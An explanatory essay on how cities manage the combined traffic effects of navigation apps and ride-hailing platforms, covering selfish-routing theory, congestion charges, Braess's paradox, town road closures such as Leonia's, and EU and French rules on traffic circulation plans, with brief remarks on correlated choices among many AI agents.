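# How cities regulate the combined effects of navigation apps, ride-hailing and delivery platforms, and what carries over to AI agents

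## Why individually sensible choices crowd shared streets

Navigation apps, ride-hailing services and delivery services all influence where vehicles go in a city. A navigation app such as Google Maps or Waze works out a route for a driver, a ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft matches passengers with nearby drivers, and a delivery company such as DoorDash matches orders with couriers. Each company's software serves its own users or its own profit, on streets that everyone shares. The resulting crowding is an *aggregate effect*, which many separate choices produce together and no single chooser intended. Cities, and sometimes states and countries, have tried to manage it with street closures, charges, data rules, vehicle caps and pay rules. Their experience may also help with AI agents, which can crowd a limited resource in much the same way when many act at once.

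### Drivers, apps and platforms

A driver who knows the area chooses a route and bears the time it takes, whereas a navigation app only gives advice, which the driver can ignore. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* explains that this advice draws on satellite positioning, digital maps and a routing algorithm. The app also uses the positions of users' devices to measure how fast traffic is moving on each road, which requires a very large number of users. According to *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025), an article on teaching computer science, an app that collects its data this way cannot work well without also changing local traffic on a large scale.

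A *platform* is a company whose software matches and directs many drivers, couriers or vehicles. It has more control than an app that gives directions, because it decides which driver gets which trip, and its pay and offers affect how many vehicles are on the road and where they wait when empty. Ride-hailing drivers can usually still choose their own streets, but in a fleet of driverless taxis the company makes that choice too. These differences matter for regulation because a turn ban binds the driver, whatever the app advised, while a limit on fleet size has to bind the platform.

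Each case involves an *optimizing agent*, meaning a person, company or program that picks the action best for its own goal. There may be fewer separate decision-makers than the number of cars suggests. *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a policy brief from the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies, says that a few providers supply driving directions to most of the US population, and that a single city can have tens of thousands of ride-hailing drivers who all use the same routing app.

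### Two roads and a thousand drivers

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the choice. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the example of a driver who takes a congested freeway because it is still a minute or two quicker than an empty back road. The extra car delays each vehicle behind it by perhaps a few seconds, which over a long queue can add up to far more time than the driver saved.

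The loss can be calculated exactly in a small example. Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every morning on one of two roads. The main road always takes 20 minutes. The back street takes 20 × (x/1,000) minutes when x drivers use it, so it is very quick when nearly empty and takes 20 minutes when everyone is on it. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a two-road case of this sort in 1920, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits him as probably the first to notice the inefficiency.

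| Drivers on the back street | Back street (minutes) | Main road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 5 | 20 | 16.25 |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 750 | 15 | 20 | 16.25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The back street is quicker as long as anyone remains on the main road, so drivers keep switching until all 1,000 are on the back street and every trip takes 20 minutes. This is a *user equilibrium*, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. The even split, with its average of 15 minutes, is the *system optimum*, the pattern with the lowest total travel time. When drivers choose selfishly, their total travel time is 20/15, or 4/3, of the optimum, a ratio that researchers call the price of anarchy.

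The traffic researcher John Wardrop described both patterns in 1952 as criteria for predicting how traffic divides among alternative routes. He thought the equal-times pattern was quite likely in practice and the minimum-average pattern was more efficient, but he acknowledged that drivers also care about comfort and road conditions.

Drivers have little reason to move to the optimum on their own. At the even split, nobody's trip takes longer than the original 20 minutes, but the half on the main road know they could save ten minutes by switching roads. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, propose taking turns. In the two-road case, drivers who alternated daily would each average 15 minutes. Rotation is harder to arrange in larger networks. In a simulation of Barcelona, the median rotation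 took 11 days to even out travel times, and 5 percent took more than 90. Any driver could still gain on a given day by breaking the schedule, so the scheme depends on drivers caring about their average, or on someone enforcing it.

User equilibrium also assumes that drivers know the travel times, and before navigation apps many did not. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 drivers know about the back street. The average trip then takes 18.2 minutes. If an app informs another 400 drivers, the average falls to 15 minutes, but once it informs the remaining 500, the average rises to 20. These numbers are invented, but in the standard model of imperfectly informed drivers, traffic similarly approaches the user equilibrium as drivers' errors shrink. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) also found, in simulations of Florence, Milan and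 Rome, that traffic converged on fewer roads as more drivers followed the apps.

### A charge equal to the delay

When x drivers use the back street, the trip takes each of them c(x) minutes, so together they spend x·c(x) minutes there. One more driver raises that total by about c(x) + x·c′(x) minutes, where c′(x) is the number of minutes each extra car adds to everyone's trip. Of this, c(x) is the new driver's own travel time. The rest is delay to the x drivers already there, which the new driver has no reason to count.

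A *marginal-cost charge* is a fee equal to the cost that one more user imposes on the others, here x·c′(x). Each extra car adds 20/1,000 of a minute, or 1.2 seconds, to every trip on the back street. With 500 drivers there, the total added delay is 500 × 0.02 = 10 minutes. If drivers value their time at $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute, the charge is $3.

Drivers who weigh both time and money will treat the $3 as ten more minutes. The back street then takes the equivalent of 0.02x + 10 minutes, against 20 on the main road, and the two are equal when x = 500. If fewer than 500 drivers use the back street, more switch to it, and if more than 500 do, some leave. So the charge produces the even split. The same reasoning applies to whole networks. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) explain in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* that if every road carries a charge equal to the delay that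 a user causes there, and everyone minimizes time plus charge, total travel time is as low as it can be.

Drivers may still see no benefit. After the charge, 500 of them drive for 20 minutes on the main road, and the other 500 drive for ten minutes and pay a charge equivalent to ten more, so everyone is as badly off as before. Together the drivers save 5,000 minutes, worth $1,500, but the authority collects the same amount from them. The drivers come out ahead only if the authority returns the money in some form, such as $1.50 a head or a bus service that they value as much. Cole and colleagues proved that in any network that joins one origin to one destination with linear delays, marginal-cost charges never reduce the drivers' combined burden of time and money unless the revenue returns to them.

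The example also assumes that every driver values time equally and that the number of trips is fixed, and neither is true in a city. When some people value their time more than others, charges of this kind lead to worse routing on some networks than no charge would. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, argue that road pricing has succeeded mainly by reducing the demand for driving, greatly helped by good public transport, so its record is weaker evidence on whether charges improve drivers' choice of routes.

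### Harm to people who are not driving

The analysis so far counts only drivers' time, so c(x) leaves out the people who live on the back street. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 90 news articles about trouble caused by navigation technology and found congestion, damage, pollution and accidents. News outlets favor stories about conflict, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common they are. Heavy through traffic also wears out roads that were not built for it, and the local authority pays for the repairs.

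The charge can account for this with one more term. Let h be the harm that each passing car does to residents of the back street, beyond what it would do on the main road. The full charge is then x·c′(x) + h. Suppose, for illustration, that h is $1.20, or four minutes at the same value of time. The best number of drivers on the back street then falls by a fifth, from 500 to 400, and the charge at that point is $3.60, made up of eight minutes for delay and four for harm to residents. Drivers' average trip lengthens by 12 seconds, from 15 minutes to 15.2.

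If h reaches $6, the best number of through drivers is zero, and closing the street to them works as well as charging them to use it. Much of the dispute over closures is about the size of h, which is hard to measure and which residents have reason to overstate and drivers to understate.

For some pollutants, h may not be positive everywhere. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) reports a simulation of Schattdorf, a Swiss village chosen for its parallel routes, in which rerouting some vehicles lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide but barely changed their exposure to carbon monoxide. Most of the drop in nitrogen dioxide exposure came with only 5 percent of vehicles rerouted in each six-minute interval. The result comes from one run in one village, but it is a reason to measure the harm street by street before assuming that every detour makes things worse.

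### How large the loss can be

The two-road example is a worst case for networks with linear delay functions, where each road takes a fixed time plus a constant amount for each car on it. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that total travel time at user equilibrium in these networks is never more than 4/3 of the optimum, whatever the shape of the network and however many drivers use it.

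A short proof in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* helps explain where the number comes from. Take a road with delay a + b·x that carries x cars at equilibrium and y at the optimum. At equilibrium everyone is already on a quickest route, so if travel times did not change, moving drivers to their optimal routes could not lower the total. Any saving has to come from roads speeding up as cars leave them. On this road that saving is b(x − y)·y, which is largest when y is half of x. The saving is then b·x²/4, which is at most a quarter of the minutes drivers spent on the road at equilibrium. The same limit applies to every road, so the optimum cannot save more than a quarter of the total. The back street reaches this limit because it has no fixed delay and goes from 1,000 cars to 500.

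Real roads slow down gently at first and then sharply as they fill, and the 4/3 bound fails for these steeper functions. If the back street's travel time is instead 20 × (x/1,000)⁴ minutes, everyone still ends up there at equilibrium and takes 20 minutes. The optimum now puts about 669 drivers on the back street, where the trip takes four minutes, and the average over both roads is 9.3 minutes. The equilibrium average is more than twice that, and Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the ratio grows without limit as the power increases. They also showed that, in this general case, the total time selfish drivers spend is never more than the total under perfect routing of twice as much traffic.

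Estimates for actual cities are much lower than these extremes. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* cites studies of Chicago and Istanbul and puts the gap in total travel time at typically a few percent. For Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for an upper bound on the ratio. But Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work with losses of up to 30 percent. Even a small percentage can mean a lot of time. In Hoffmann and colleagues' own simulation of Barcelona, the difference was 670 vehicle-hours.

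If only drivers' total time counts, a gap of a few percent is a rather weak argument for a city to take over route choice. But according to the textbook, the two patterns can differ much more in the traffic they put on particular streets. A network can be close to its optimum in total minutes while a few residential blocks carry several times the traffic they otherwise would. I think a resident would say that most disputes between cities and navigation companies are about the traffic on those blocks.

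### Braess's paradox

When drivers each choose their own fastest route, a new road can also make every trip slower. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968, and the example here scales up the numbers that Roughgarden and Tardos use. Again, 1,000 drivers travel from a start to a finish. The northern route begins with a narrow bridge that takes 20 × (x/1,000) minutes when x drivers use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 20 minutes. The southern route begins with another wide road and ends with another narrow bridge, with the same travel times. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each bridge takes ten minutes and every trip takes 30.

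Now the city opens a link from the end of the northern bridge to the beginning of the southern one, so short that it takes almost no time to travel. The first driver to try it crosses both bridges in 20 minutes and saves ten. Others follow until all 1,000 drivers cross both bridges, which now take 20 minutes each, so every trip takes 40 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, because each wide road also takes 20 minutes and a driver who uses one must still cross a full bridge.

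Closing the link brings everyone back to 30 minutes. So does a $3 charge on the link alone, which nobody ends up paying because the shortcut no longer saves anything. Marginal-cost charges on the two bridges also bring the trip to 30 minutes, but each driver pays $3 and is no better off than without the charges unless the revenue is returned to drivers. Cole and colleagues showed that in networks with linear delays, removing the best choice of roads helps drivers at least as much as any set of charges, counting the money paid. However, it is hard to know which road to close. The paradox has been reported in real cities. In Stuttgart, traffic reportedly failed to improve after road investments in 1969 until a newly built section was closed again, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

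### Many agents making the same choice

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over several steps on behalf of a person or organization. *Correlated behavior* means that many agents make the same choice at once because they share a model, a data source or a message. They do not have to communicate or intend to act together. In *Re-routing game* (2024), simulated vehicles formed herds even though each switched routes greedily and without coordination.

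Correlated choices can make trips longer than they would be at user equilibrium, where drivers have had time to adjust to one another. Suppose the main road in the two-road example took 15 minutes. At equilibrium, 750 drivers would use the back street, and every trip would take 15 minutes. If all 1,000 drivers were told the back street was clear and took it, each trip would take 20 minutes. Shared information can also shorten trips. Carissimo and colleagues used recommendations to steer simple learning agents toward the optimum on Braess's network.

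### What a local authority controls

An *instrument* is a rule, charge, limit or reporting duty that an authority uses to change an aggregate effect. A local authority generally controls the layout of its own streets, kerb use, certain permits and some fees, though it may need a higher government's consent for a large fee, as New York City did for its congestion charge. It rarely controls the routing software. *Preemption* is when a higher government's law removes a local authority's power to regulate something, and it has been especially important for driverless taxis.

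Cities have therefore often started by changing the street itself. UC ITS describes planners who add stop signs, speed bumps and turn restrictions in the hope that the apps will detect a slower street and send drivers elsewhere. In the two-road example, obstacles that add ten minutes to the back street would halve its traffic, just as the $3 charge does. But the 500 drivers who stay would each lose ten minutes, whereas the charge would raise $1,500 that the authority could return. The average trip would still take 20 minutes, and only the people who live on the back street would benefit.

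## Navigation apps on local streets: closures, signs and turn bans

When traffic backs up on a highway, a navigation app may send drivers through the nearest town. Towns have responded by asking the app companies to stop, putting up signs, banning turns and closing streets to outsiders. Some residents have tried to fool the apps with false reports. How well each tactic works depends largely on how an app chooses a route.

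### How an app chooses a route

Routing software represents the road network as a graph, in which the points are intersections and the links are stretches of road. The app estimates the travel time on each link from the speeds of its users' phones and from past traffic at the same hour. When a driver enters a destination, the software adds up the times along possible routes and recommends the quickest, or one nearly as quick. It can repeat the calculation during the trip as speeds change.

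Suppose a driver is approaching a two-mile stretch of highway, which takes two minutes at 60 mph. The alternative is 2.5 miles of residential streets, which take six minutes at 25 mph plus another minute at stop signs. The app keeps the driver on the highway until traffic there slows to about 17 mph, when both routes take seven minutes. At 10 mph the highway takes 12 minutes, and the app can save the driver five minutes with a route through the neighborhood.

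This calculation treats a residential street as spare capacity because few cars use it and they move freely. If traffic rises from 100 cars an hour to 400, a car passes every nine seconds instead of every 36. Residents will notice, but the cars may still travel at 25 mph, so the street's travel time hardly changes and the app keeps recommending it. Travel time rises only once a queue forms, perhaps where the side street rejoins the main road. The calculation leaves out noise and blocked driveways.

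Navigation services optimize for different things. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues) compares six routing options from four companies. One TomTom option minimizes travel time and another balances time against fuel, while Mapbox favors routes with a low probability of slowdowns. The companies do not publish their algorithms, but the recommended routes overlapped by 70 to 97 percent on average. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's tests of routing that considers the whole network.

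### Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia and colleagues simulated what happens as more drivers follow an app by feeding these companies' routes into SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They based the trips on GPS records from private vehicles. They raised the share of vehicles following a single service's routes from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points. The other vehicles took the fastest route with random errors, to imitate drivers who rely on habit and incomplete knowledge. The researchers ran each setting ten times, in both light and heavy traffic.

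Route diversity, measured as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used, rose at first by about 1 percent at most. It fell once adoption passed roughly 25 to 50 percent, because an app tends to give the same route to everyone making the same trip. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions dropped as the first drivers adopted an app, but in most cases the savings leveled off or shrank as adoption grew.

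| City | Drop in road segments used at full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions | Emission savings at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 70–80% | About 27% |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 60–70% for Mapbox and Bing, 100% for Google and TomTom | About 12% for Mapbox and Bing, 19–22% for Google and TomTom |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 20–70%, depending on the service | 3.3% on average |

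In Rome, four of the six options eventually produced higher emissions than if nobody had used an app. The increase reached 9.1 percent for Bing and 2.2 percent for Google Maps. The fuel-saving option followed much the same pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when everyone takes it.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a simple grid of streets. When every vehicle made the same trip, emissions kept falling even as the routes converged. When two streams of traffic crossed, the emissions savings leveled off, as they had in the cities. Converging routes therefore seem to do the most harm where streams of traffic interfere with each other.

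In the simulations, traffic mostly moved toward highways and main roads rather than back streets. These larger roads make up about 6 percent of each network, but as app adoption went from zero to full, their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent in Florence and from 10 to 26 percent in Milan. The simulations used routes for typical traffic rather than live conditions, so the routes could not respond to an accident or an unusual jam. The simulations also left out Waze, which has no public interface for requesting routes. They therefore provide little evidence on the sudden diversions that small towns complain about.

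A simulation also cannot establish how real drivers would behave without an app. The random errors could make a road seem to take up to five times as long as it really would. Limits of three and seven times gave similar results, but all three limits are assumptions about drivers. Vehicles with and without the app shared roads, so the experiment could not isolate the app's effect, which the researchers think they underestimated. For field evidence, they cite a 2021 Google study of Salt Lake City that found average reductions of 6.5 percent in travel time and 1.7 percent in carbon dioxide emissions, but outside researchers cannot replicate it.

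### Leonia's closed streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a town of about 9,200 people a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to New York City. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), but officials blamed apps such as Waze for a recent surge. Mayor Judah Zeigler said one main street, Fort Lee Road, carried 4,000 vehicles a day, but 12,000 when the bridge backed up, as Olohan reported in *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*.

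On January 22, 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets to through traffic from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. daily. Residents and people with a destination in the town could still use them, but other drivers risked a $200 fine. The police chief persuaded navigation companies to program the restrictions into their apps, and Daily Voice reported that it worked. Brazeal (2018), in *Roads for Residents Only*, also described calmer streets. After a month, police had issued no summonses, so the new routes and the threat of a fine probably kept many drivers away. They also kept some customers away from local shops, and Zeigler admitted that the "Do Not Enter" signs had been a mistake.

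Within weeks, in mid-March, the state attorney general's office called the closures legally invalid (Olohan, *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*). Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer, had already sued the borough, and the state's Department of Transportation joined the case. On August 30, 2018, a judge voided the ordinances. Bariso (2018) explained in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* that a local traffic rule needs state approval if it affects a state road, which includes any rule that applies at or within 500 feet of an intersection with a state road. Many of the closed streets met Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had no approval. The judge also struck down the other closures because the few remaining streets would not have served the town's purpose. CBS News reported that the ruling also required Leonia to take down its signs and notify the apps.

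In September 2018 Leonia passed replacement ordinances covering about 55 streets. The state transportation commissioner rejected them without reviewing the town's evidence, reasoning that towns had no power to create "no through" streets. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered a proper review in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), but the commissioner rejected the ordinances again in October 2020. Leonia had relied on a 1998 report and had not supplied its engineer's certification, and the commissioner expected the restrictions to create new hazards. State traffic counts also did not show that the rush-hour congestion came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. The same court upheld the decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

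The state's counts give some reason to doubt the usual account, repeated by Cornacchia and colleagues, that apps overwhelmed Leonia with traffic. The counts came from the department that opposed the closures, and Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported its case. But Leonia relied on a 1998 report, so its traffic problem probably began before the apps.

As of November 2025, the Borough of Leonia's published code still contained the ban and the $200 penalty, but the ban has no force under state law without the commissioner's approval. A separate provision, which the council amended in December 2018, lets the mayor close streets when public safety requires it, for up to 48 hours at a time. This could help in an emergency but could not replace a daily rush-hour closure.

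### Why a sign works where a request fails

Los Altos Hills, California, straddles Interstate 280, and Waze was sending highway traffic through it. The town asked Waze to remove three roads from its map, but Waze refused. In May 2017 the town put up "No Thru Traffic" signs on those roads at the town limit, and Waze stopped directing drivers along them, as Brasuell described in *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* (2017). Waze made this change although the signs were still on trial and the town was not pursuing violators. The change in routing does not show how many cars stayed away.

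The request was for Waze to hide roads that anyone could legally use. If Waze agreed, every neighborhood with unwelcome traffic could ask for the same thing. A posted restriction changes which trips are legal, so an app that ignored it would give its users bad directions. The company made this distinction in a statement about Baxter Street, a steep street in Los Angeles, promising that the map would reflect turn restrictions and other measures by local agencies, including any on Baxter Street. Readers quoted the statement in the comments on Techdirt's *L.A. Lawmakers Looking To Take Legal Action Against Google* (2018).

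A sign is also easy to verify. In *Town Request for Scheduled Daily Road Restrictions*, a discussion on Waze's forum, a volunteer map editor asked for photographs of the signs before adding a town's restrictions. The editor warned that the software limits what volunteers can do for whole neighborhoods. Google, which owns Waze, lets approved partners enter temporary closures themselves, and Waze then sends no traffic to the closed road.

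In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), the Rutgers planning professor Kelcie Ralph asks why Leonia did not slow traffic on its streets instead. It can take a lot of delay to stop an app from recommending a route. In the earlier example, ten more stop signs at 15 seconds each would add two and a half minutes to the residential route. The app would still recommend that route whenever highway traffic fell below about 13 mph, and residents would face the stop signs all day. A ban on through traffic removes the route from the app's options however slow the highway gets, and the town can limit the ban to rush hour.

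Some residents tried to achieve the same result by feeding Waze false reports to keep traffic out of their neighborhoods (Schneier 2016, *Waze Data Poisoning*). According to Google's *Report road closures*, a reported closure immediately changes the route of the person who reports it, but it appears on the map only after other users report the same closure. Waze removes it once users start driving on the road again. A group of neighbors might therefore get a false closure onto the map, but it would soon disappear as other drivers used the road, whereas a real restriction stays on the map even if some drivers ignore it.

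### Turn bans in Fremont and Bellevue

Fremont, California, lies between Silicon Valley and the homes of many people who work there. Local drivers had long used Mission Boulevard as an alternative to Interstate 680, which runs parallel to it, and navigation apps brought in drivers from elsewhere. *Cut-Through Traffic Mitigation Research* (Ackermann, Solomon and Schiesel, 2020), a review for the city of Alexandria, Virginia, describes Fremont's response, which began in 2016. Fremont banned turns at peak hours in four neighborhoods, added stop signs on another parallel road and changed the signals on Mission Boulevard to make the trip slower. It also had the traffic lights on the highway's entrance ramps switched on to keep the highway moving.

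Cut-through traffic fell by 70 to 90 percent in the neighborhoods with turn bans, and congestion on Mission Boulevard fell by 33 percent. The review gives no vehicle counts for these percentages, and Fremont had set no targets in advance. The city made several changes, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Fremont also joined Waze's program for exchanging data with cities, but this did little to reduce the traffic. The apps stopped sending drivers to residential streets only when the restrictions and signal changes took effect.

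Bellevue, Washington, tried a smaller version in its Woodridge neighborhood, on a program budget of $25,000. An afternoon turn ban, a new all-way stop and "residential area" signs together cut the targeted left turns by 75 to 80 percent. Routing apps stopped sending drivers through the area, and traffic fell on most of its streets. But Woodridge has few entrances, so drivers could not easily switch to a nearby street. A neighborhood on an open grid might see less benefit.

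Adding a turn ban to a navigation app's map does not always keep drivers off a street. In *No thoroughfare street in Studio City, CA*, another discussion on Waze's forum, a Los Angeles resident complained of blocked driveways even though Waze's map already contained the morning turn ban and police were ticketing drivers. The drivers may have used another app, come by another route or already known the way, and correcting Waze's map would not stop any of them.

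### Where the traffic goes

Closing a street keeps drivers off it but may not reduce the number of people driving. Suppose 300 drivers cut through a neighborhood on three parallel streets, 100 on each. If the city closes one street and its drivers divide evenly between the other two, each of those now carries 150. A count on the closed street alone would suggest complete success, even though 300 drivers still cut through the neighborhood. A useful evaluation therefore has to count traffic on nearby streets and the main road too, since drivers will settle into a new user equilibrium on the streets that remain open.

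Fremont found that some of its through traffic had moved to other local streets as the apps adjusted. Something similar happened in Southern Shores, a beach town in North Carolina. According to The Drive's *Communities are telling Waze to stop sending traffic through them* (2023), blocking one road there with signs and barricades made congestion worse on another, and the barricades led to confrontations with drivers and residents. The town adopted a resolution after talks with Waze. If such a resolution only asks for help, Waze can refuse, as it did in Los Altos Hills. If it legally restricts the streets, Waze can add the restriction to its map, but drivers will still need to use other roads.

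Zeigler said Leonia's aim was to redirect cars to the main roads rather than to reduce their number. He reported that neighboring Fort Lee was happy with the result, but dozens of people from Englewood, on another side of town, turned up to complain of longer trips and police stops. Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, objected in SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018): "These are public streets, so where do you draw the line?"

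The judge in the Leonia case thought that passing drivers would lose more from the closures than residents would gain. The judge reasoned that residents could leave for work or school a few minutes earlier and had lived with the traffic for years. The town had cited a rise in incidents involving pedestrians and vehicles to justify the closures. The judge and the town disagreed about h in the earlier calculation, which stands for the harm that each passing car does to residents.

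Restrictions can also hurt residents. In Fremont, the slower signals and turn bans lengthened trips for people along Mission Boulevard, including some whose streets had never had a problem. Falls Church, Virginia, gives nearby residents permits that exempt them from its restrictions. The permits make a ban easier on residents, but police then have to tell residents from other drivers. West Palm Beach, Florida, discourages route restrictions and instead slows traffic across the city, because restrictions can send speeding cars to other streets and delay emergency vehicles.

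### The case for better main roads

An app recommends a side street because the main road is slower, so improving the main road should remove the incentive to leave it. In the earlier example, keeping highway traffic above 17 mph would be enough. Fremont's ramp signals apply this idea by controlling how quickly cars join the highway. Techdirt makes a broader argument about Los Angeles, where council members were looking for a way to take legal action against Google. Techdirt argues that only the city can fix the problem, because Google does not plan the city's roads or control access to them.

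*A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 56 cities, gives this argument some support. The researchers measured how many separate routes a driver could reasonably take, counting those up to 30 percent longer than the fastest. Drivers had fewer alternatives near highways and ring roads, because most good routes used the same fast road. When the researchers lowered the speed limits on these roads in their model, other streets became competitive, and in most cities a 50 percent cut had the greatest effect. A town that wants to keep through traffic off its side streets should therefore be careful about slowing its main roads.

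But drivers may need those side streets when the main road fills up. Among trips with almost no alternatives, 12.5 percent were severely congested, compared with 2.2 percent of trips with the most alternatives. This is only an association, and the study did not measure harm to residents. Still, it suggests that concentrating traffic on main roads can worsen congestion, even if most residents want it kept there. A wider or faster road can also attract new trips, which use up some of the improvement.

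A town with cut-through traffic often does not control the congested road that drivers are avoiding, either. Leonia could not widen the George Washington Bridge, and Zeigler said talks with the Port Authority, which runs it, were moving "at a snail's pace." Fremont concluded that its traffic came from a regional shortage of housing near jobs and of good alternatives to driving, and it stopped adding restrictions one neighborhood at a time. It also began asking other Bay Area governments to support state rules that would prevent apps from routing non-local trips onto residential streets.

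## Requiring navigation apps to follow a city's road plan

The European Union already has a rule roughly like the one Fremont wanted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022) lets a city publish a *traffic circulation plan*, a lasting plan for which roads should carry which traffic, in machine-readable form. Navigation services must then take the plan into account, even on streets that stay open to everyone. Los Altos Hills had no such option and could only ask Waze to cooperate voluntarily until it put up signs. But the regulation doesn't specify how much an app must change its routes, and the best evidence that changing them can ease traffic comes from an experiment Google ran without such a law.

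### How a plan reaches an app

POLIS's *Digitising Traffic Circulation Plans* (2024), a position paper from a network of European cities and regions, proposes that the authority managing the roads first classify them by physical design and then give each one a function that the design can support. POLIS suggests using an existing European scale, which runs from 0 for motorways to 8 for footpaths and stairs. A local road at level 5 can carry important through traffic, while a road at level 7 serves only the destinations along it.

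If these levels are not enough, the authority can add more specific requests. It might ask apps to avoid the streets around a school when children arrive and leave, or to keep drivers on a congested main road unless they are near the start or end of their trip.

The authority makes the plan available through its country's national access point, a single digital entry point to road data from many sources. App companies collect the data there and match it to their own maps. Under Article 5(4), they must "process and include" any plan they can obtain this way, along with traffic rules and restrictions, at no extra cost to users.

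Authorities do not have to make a plan, and the regulation does not require them to digitize one that exists only on paper. In late 2024, according to POLIS, cities had usually written their plans as text, sometimes with a map, and had no common definition of what a plan should contain. The standard data formats had no clear place for such plans. Helmond, in the Netherlands, had put its road functions on a digital map, but not always in a format that a national access point could accept.

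The Belgian city of Ghent has one of the best-known plans. Traffic counters had shown that nearly 40 percent of the motor traffic in its center was only passing through. In 2017 the city divided the area around the center into six sections and changed driving directions so that cars can move between sections only by the inner ring road. Apps already have to follow those directions because they are traffic rules. Article 5(4) matters more on streets where through traffic remains legal, and POLIS wants circulation plans to redirect drivers on those streets without closing roads.

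### How much weight a plan carries

Suppose a driver is again choosing between two miles of highway and a residential route that takes seven minutes, and the city has given the residential streets a low level. If the app adds one minute to the residential route in its calculation, it will send the driver through the neighborhood when highway traffic falls below 15 mph, instead of about 17 mph with no added time. If it adds five minutes, it will do so only when traffic falls below 10 mph. Both versions process and include the plan, but residents would notice a large difference. A company might argue that it complies if it shows the road's level on the map and leaves its routes unchanged.

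The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give some support to each reading. In one recital, the European Commission wrote that traffic services should "reflect the priorities of road authorities", which suggests that routes should change. In another, it described the reuse of plans as a way to get relevant information to road users, which an on-screen notice could do.

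Gerard van Dijck, of the Dutch transport institute CROW, takes the stronger view in POLIS's *Guiding the (Traffic) Flow* (2025). He expects authorities to define how each road should function and companies to keep control of their algorithms. The company would still choose between a one-minute and a five-minute penalty. Competition would favor the one-minute penalty, because it would give the app's users faster routes.

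### Dates and checks

The regulation has applied since January 1, 2025. Some of its duties cover only motorways and other major roads until the end of 2027, but companies must already include a city's circulation plan for ordinary streets if the city has published one.

POLIS explains that a 2023 change to EU law also places a duty on authorities, which must provide any plan they develop after 2028 in machine-readable form. The duty covers major roads and the streets of certain large cities. In those cities, a country may limit the duty to streets with more than 7,000 vehicles a day. This limit could exclude many of the streets where residents most want less through traffic. For comparison, Fort Lee Road in Leonia carried 4,000 vehicles on an ordinary day.

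Each country must check whether companies and authorities comply. It can ask a company to describe its service and to declare, with evidence, that it meets the requirements, and it must verify a random selection of these declarations. The regulation sets no fine. An inspector could easily test whether an app recommends a certain residential street at rush hour, but without agreement on how much weight an app must give the city's plan, the result would not establish whether the company had broken the rule.

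Van Dijck dates the duty on companies to 2022. But in an earlier reply on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, the French government wrote that a 2015 regulation already required companies to take account of circulation plans. The government thought companies lacked data in a form they could use. If so, a stronger duty on companies will achieve little until cities publish their plans.

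### Secondary roads in France

French law is more specific about the required result. Article L. 1115-8-1 of the transport code, which parliament added in August 2021, prohibits navigation services from promoting the massive use of secondary roads to relieve roads meant for heavy traffic. The services must also show restrictions in low-emission zones and rank their suggested routes by environmental impact.

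Under Decree 2022-1119 of August 2022, the local authority with traffic police powers may classify a road as secondary if it was not meant for intensive through traffic. If the area has a mobility plan, the classification must stay within the plan's limits. Navigation services must then try to offer a route that avoids heavy use of the road.

A duty to try is hard to enforce. "Massive use" is also a combined effect, while each company controls only its own advice. If a street carries 100 cars an hour and four apps each send it another 75, traffic quadruples to 400 cars an hour, but each company can point out that its app accounts for less than a fifth of them.

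The duty also has exceptions for events on the main network, including closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather. Ordinary rush-hour congestion is not an exception, so the law covers shortcuts that drivers use daily to avoid it. But a village has less protection when an accident blocks the highway, which is when diverted traffic may be heaviest.

In May 2023 the Socialist deputy Dominique Potier complained to the government, in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, that the decree was not working. Potier wrote that apps still recommended the shortest or fastest route and sent trucks along secondary roads past schools and through narrow streets, and asked how the government would make the companies comply.

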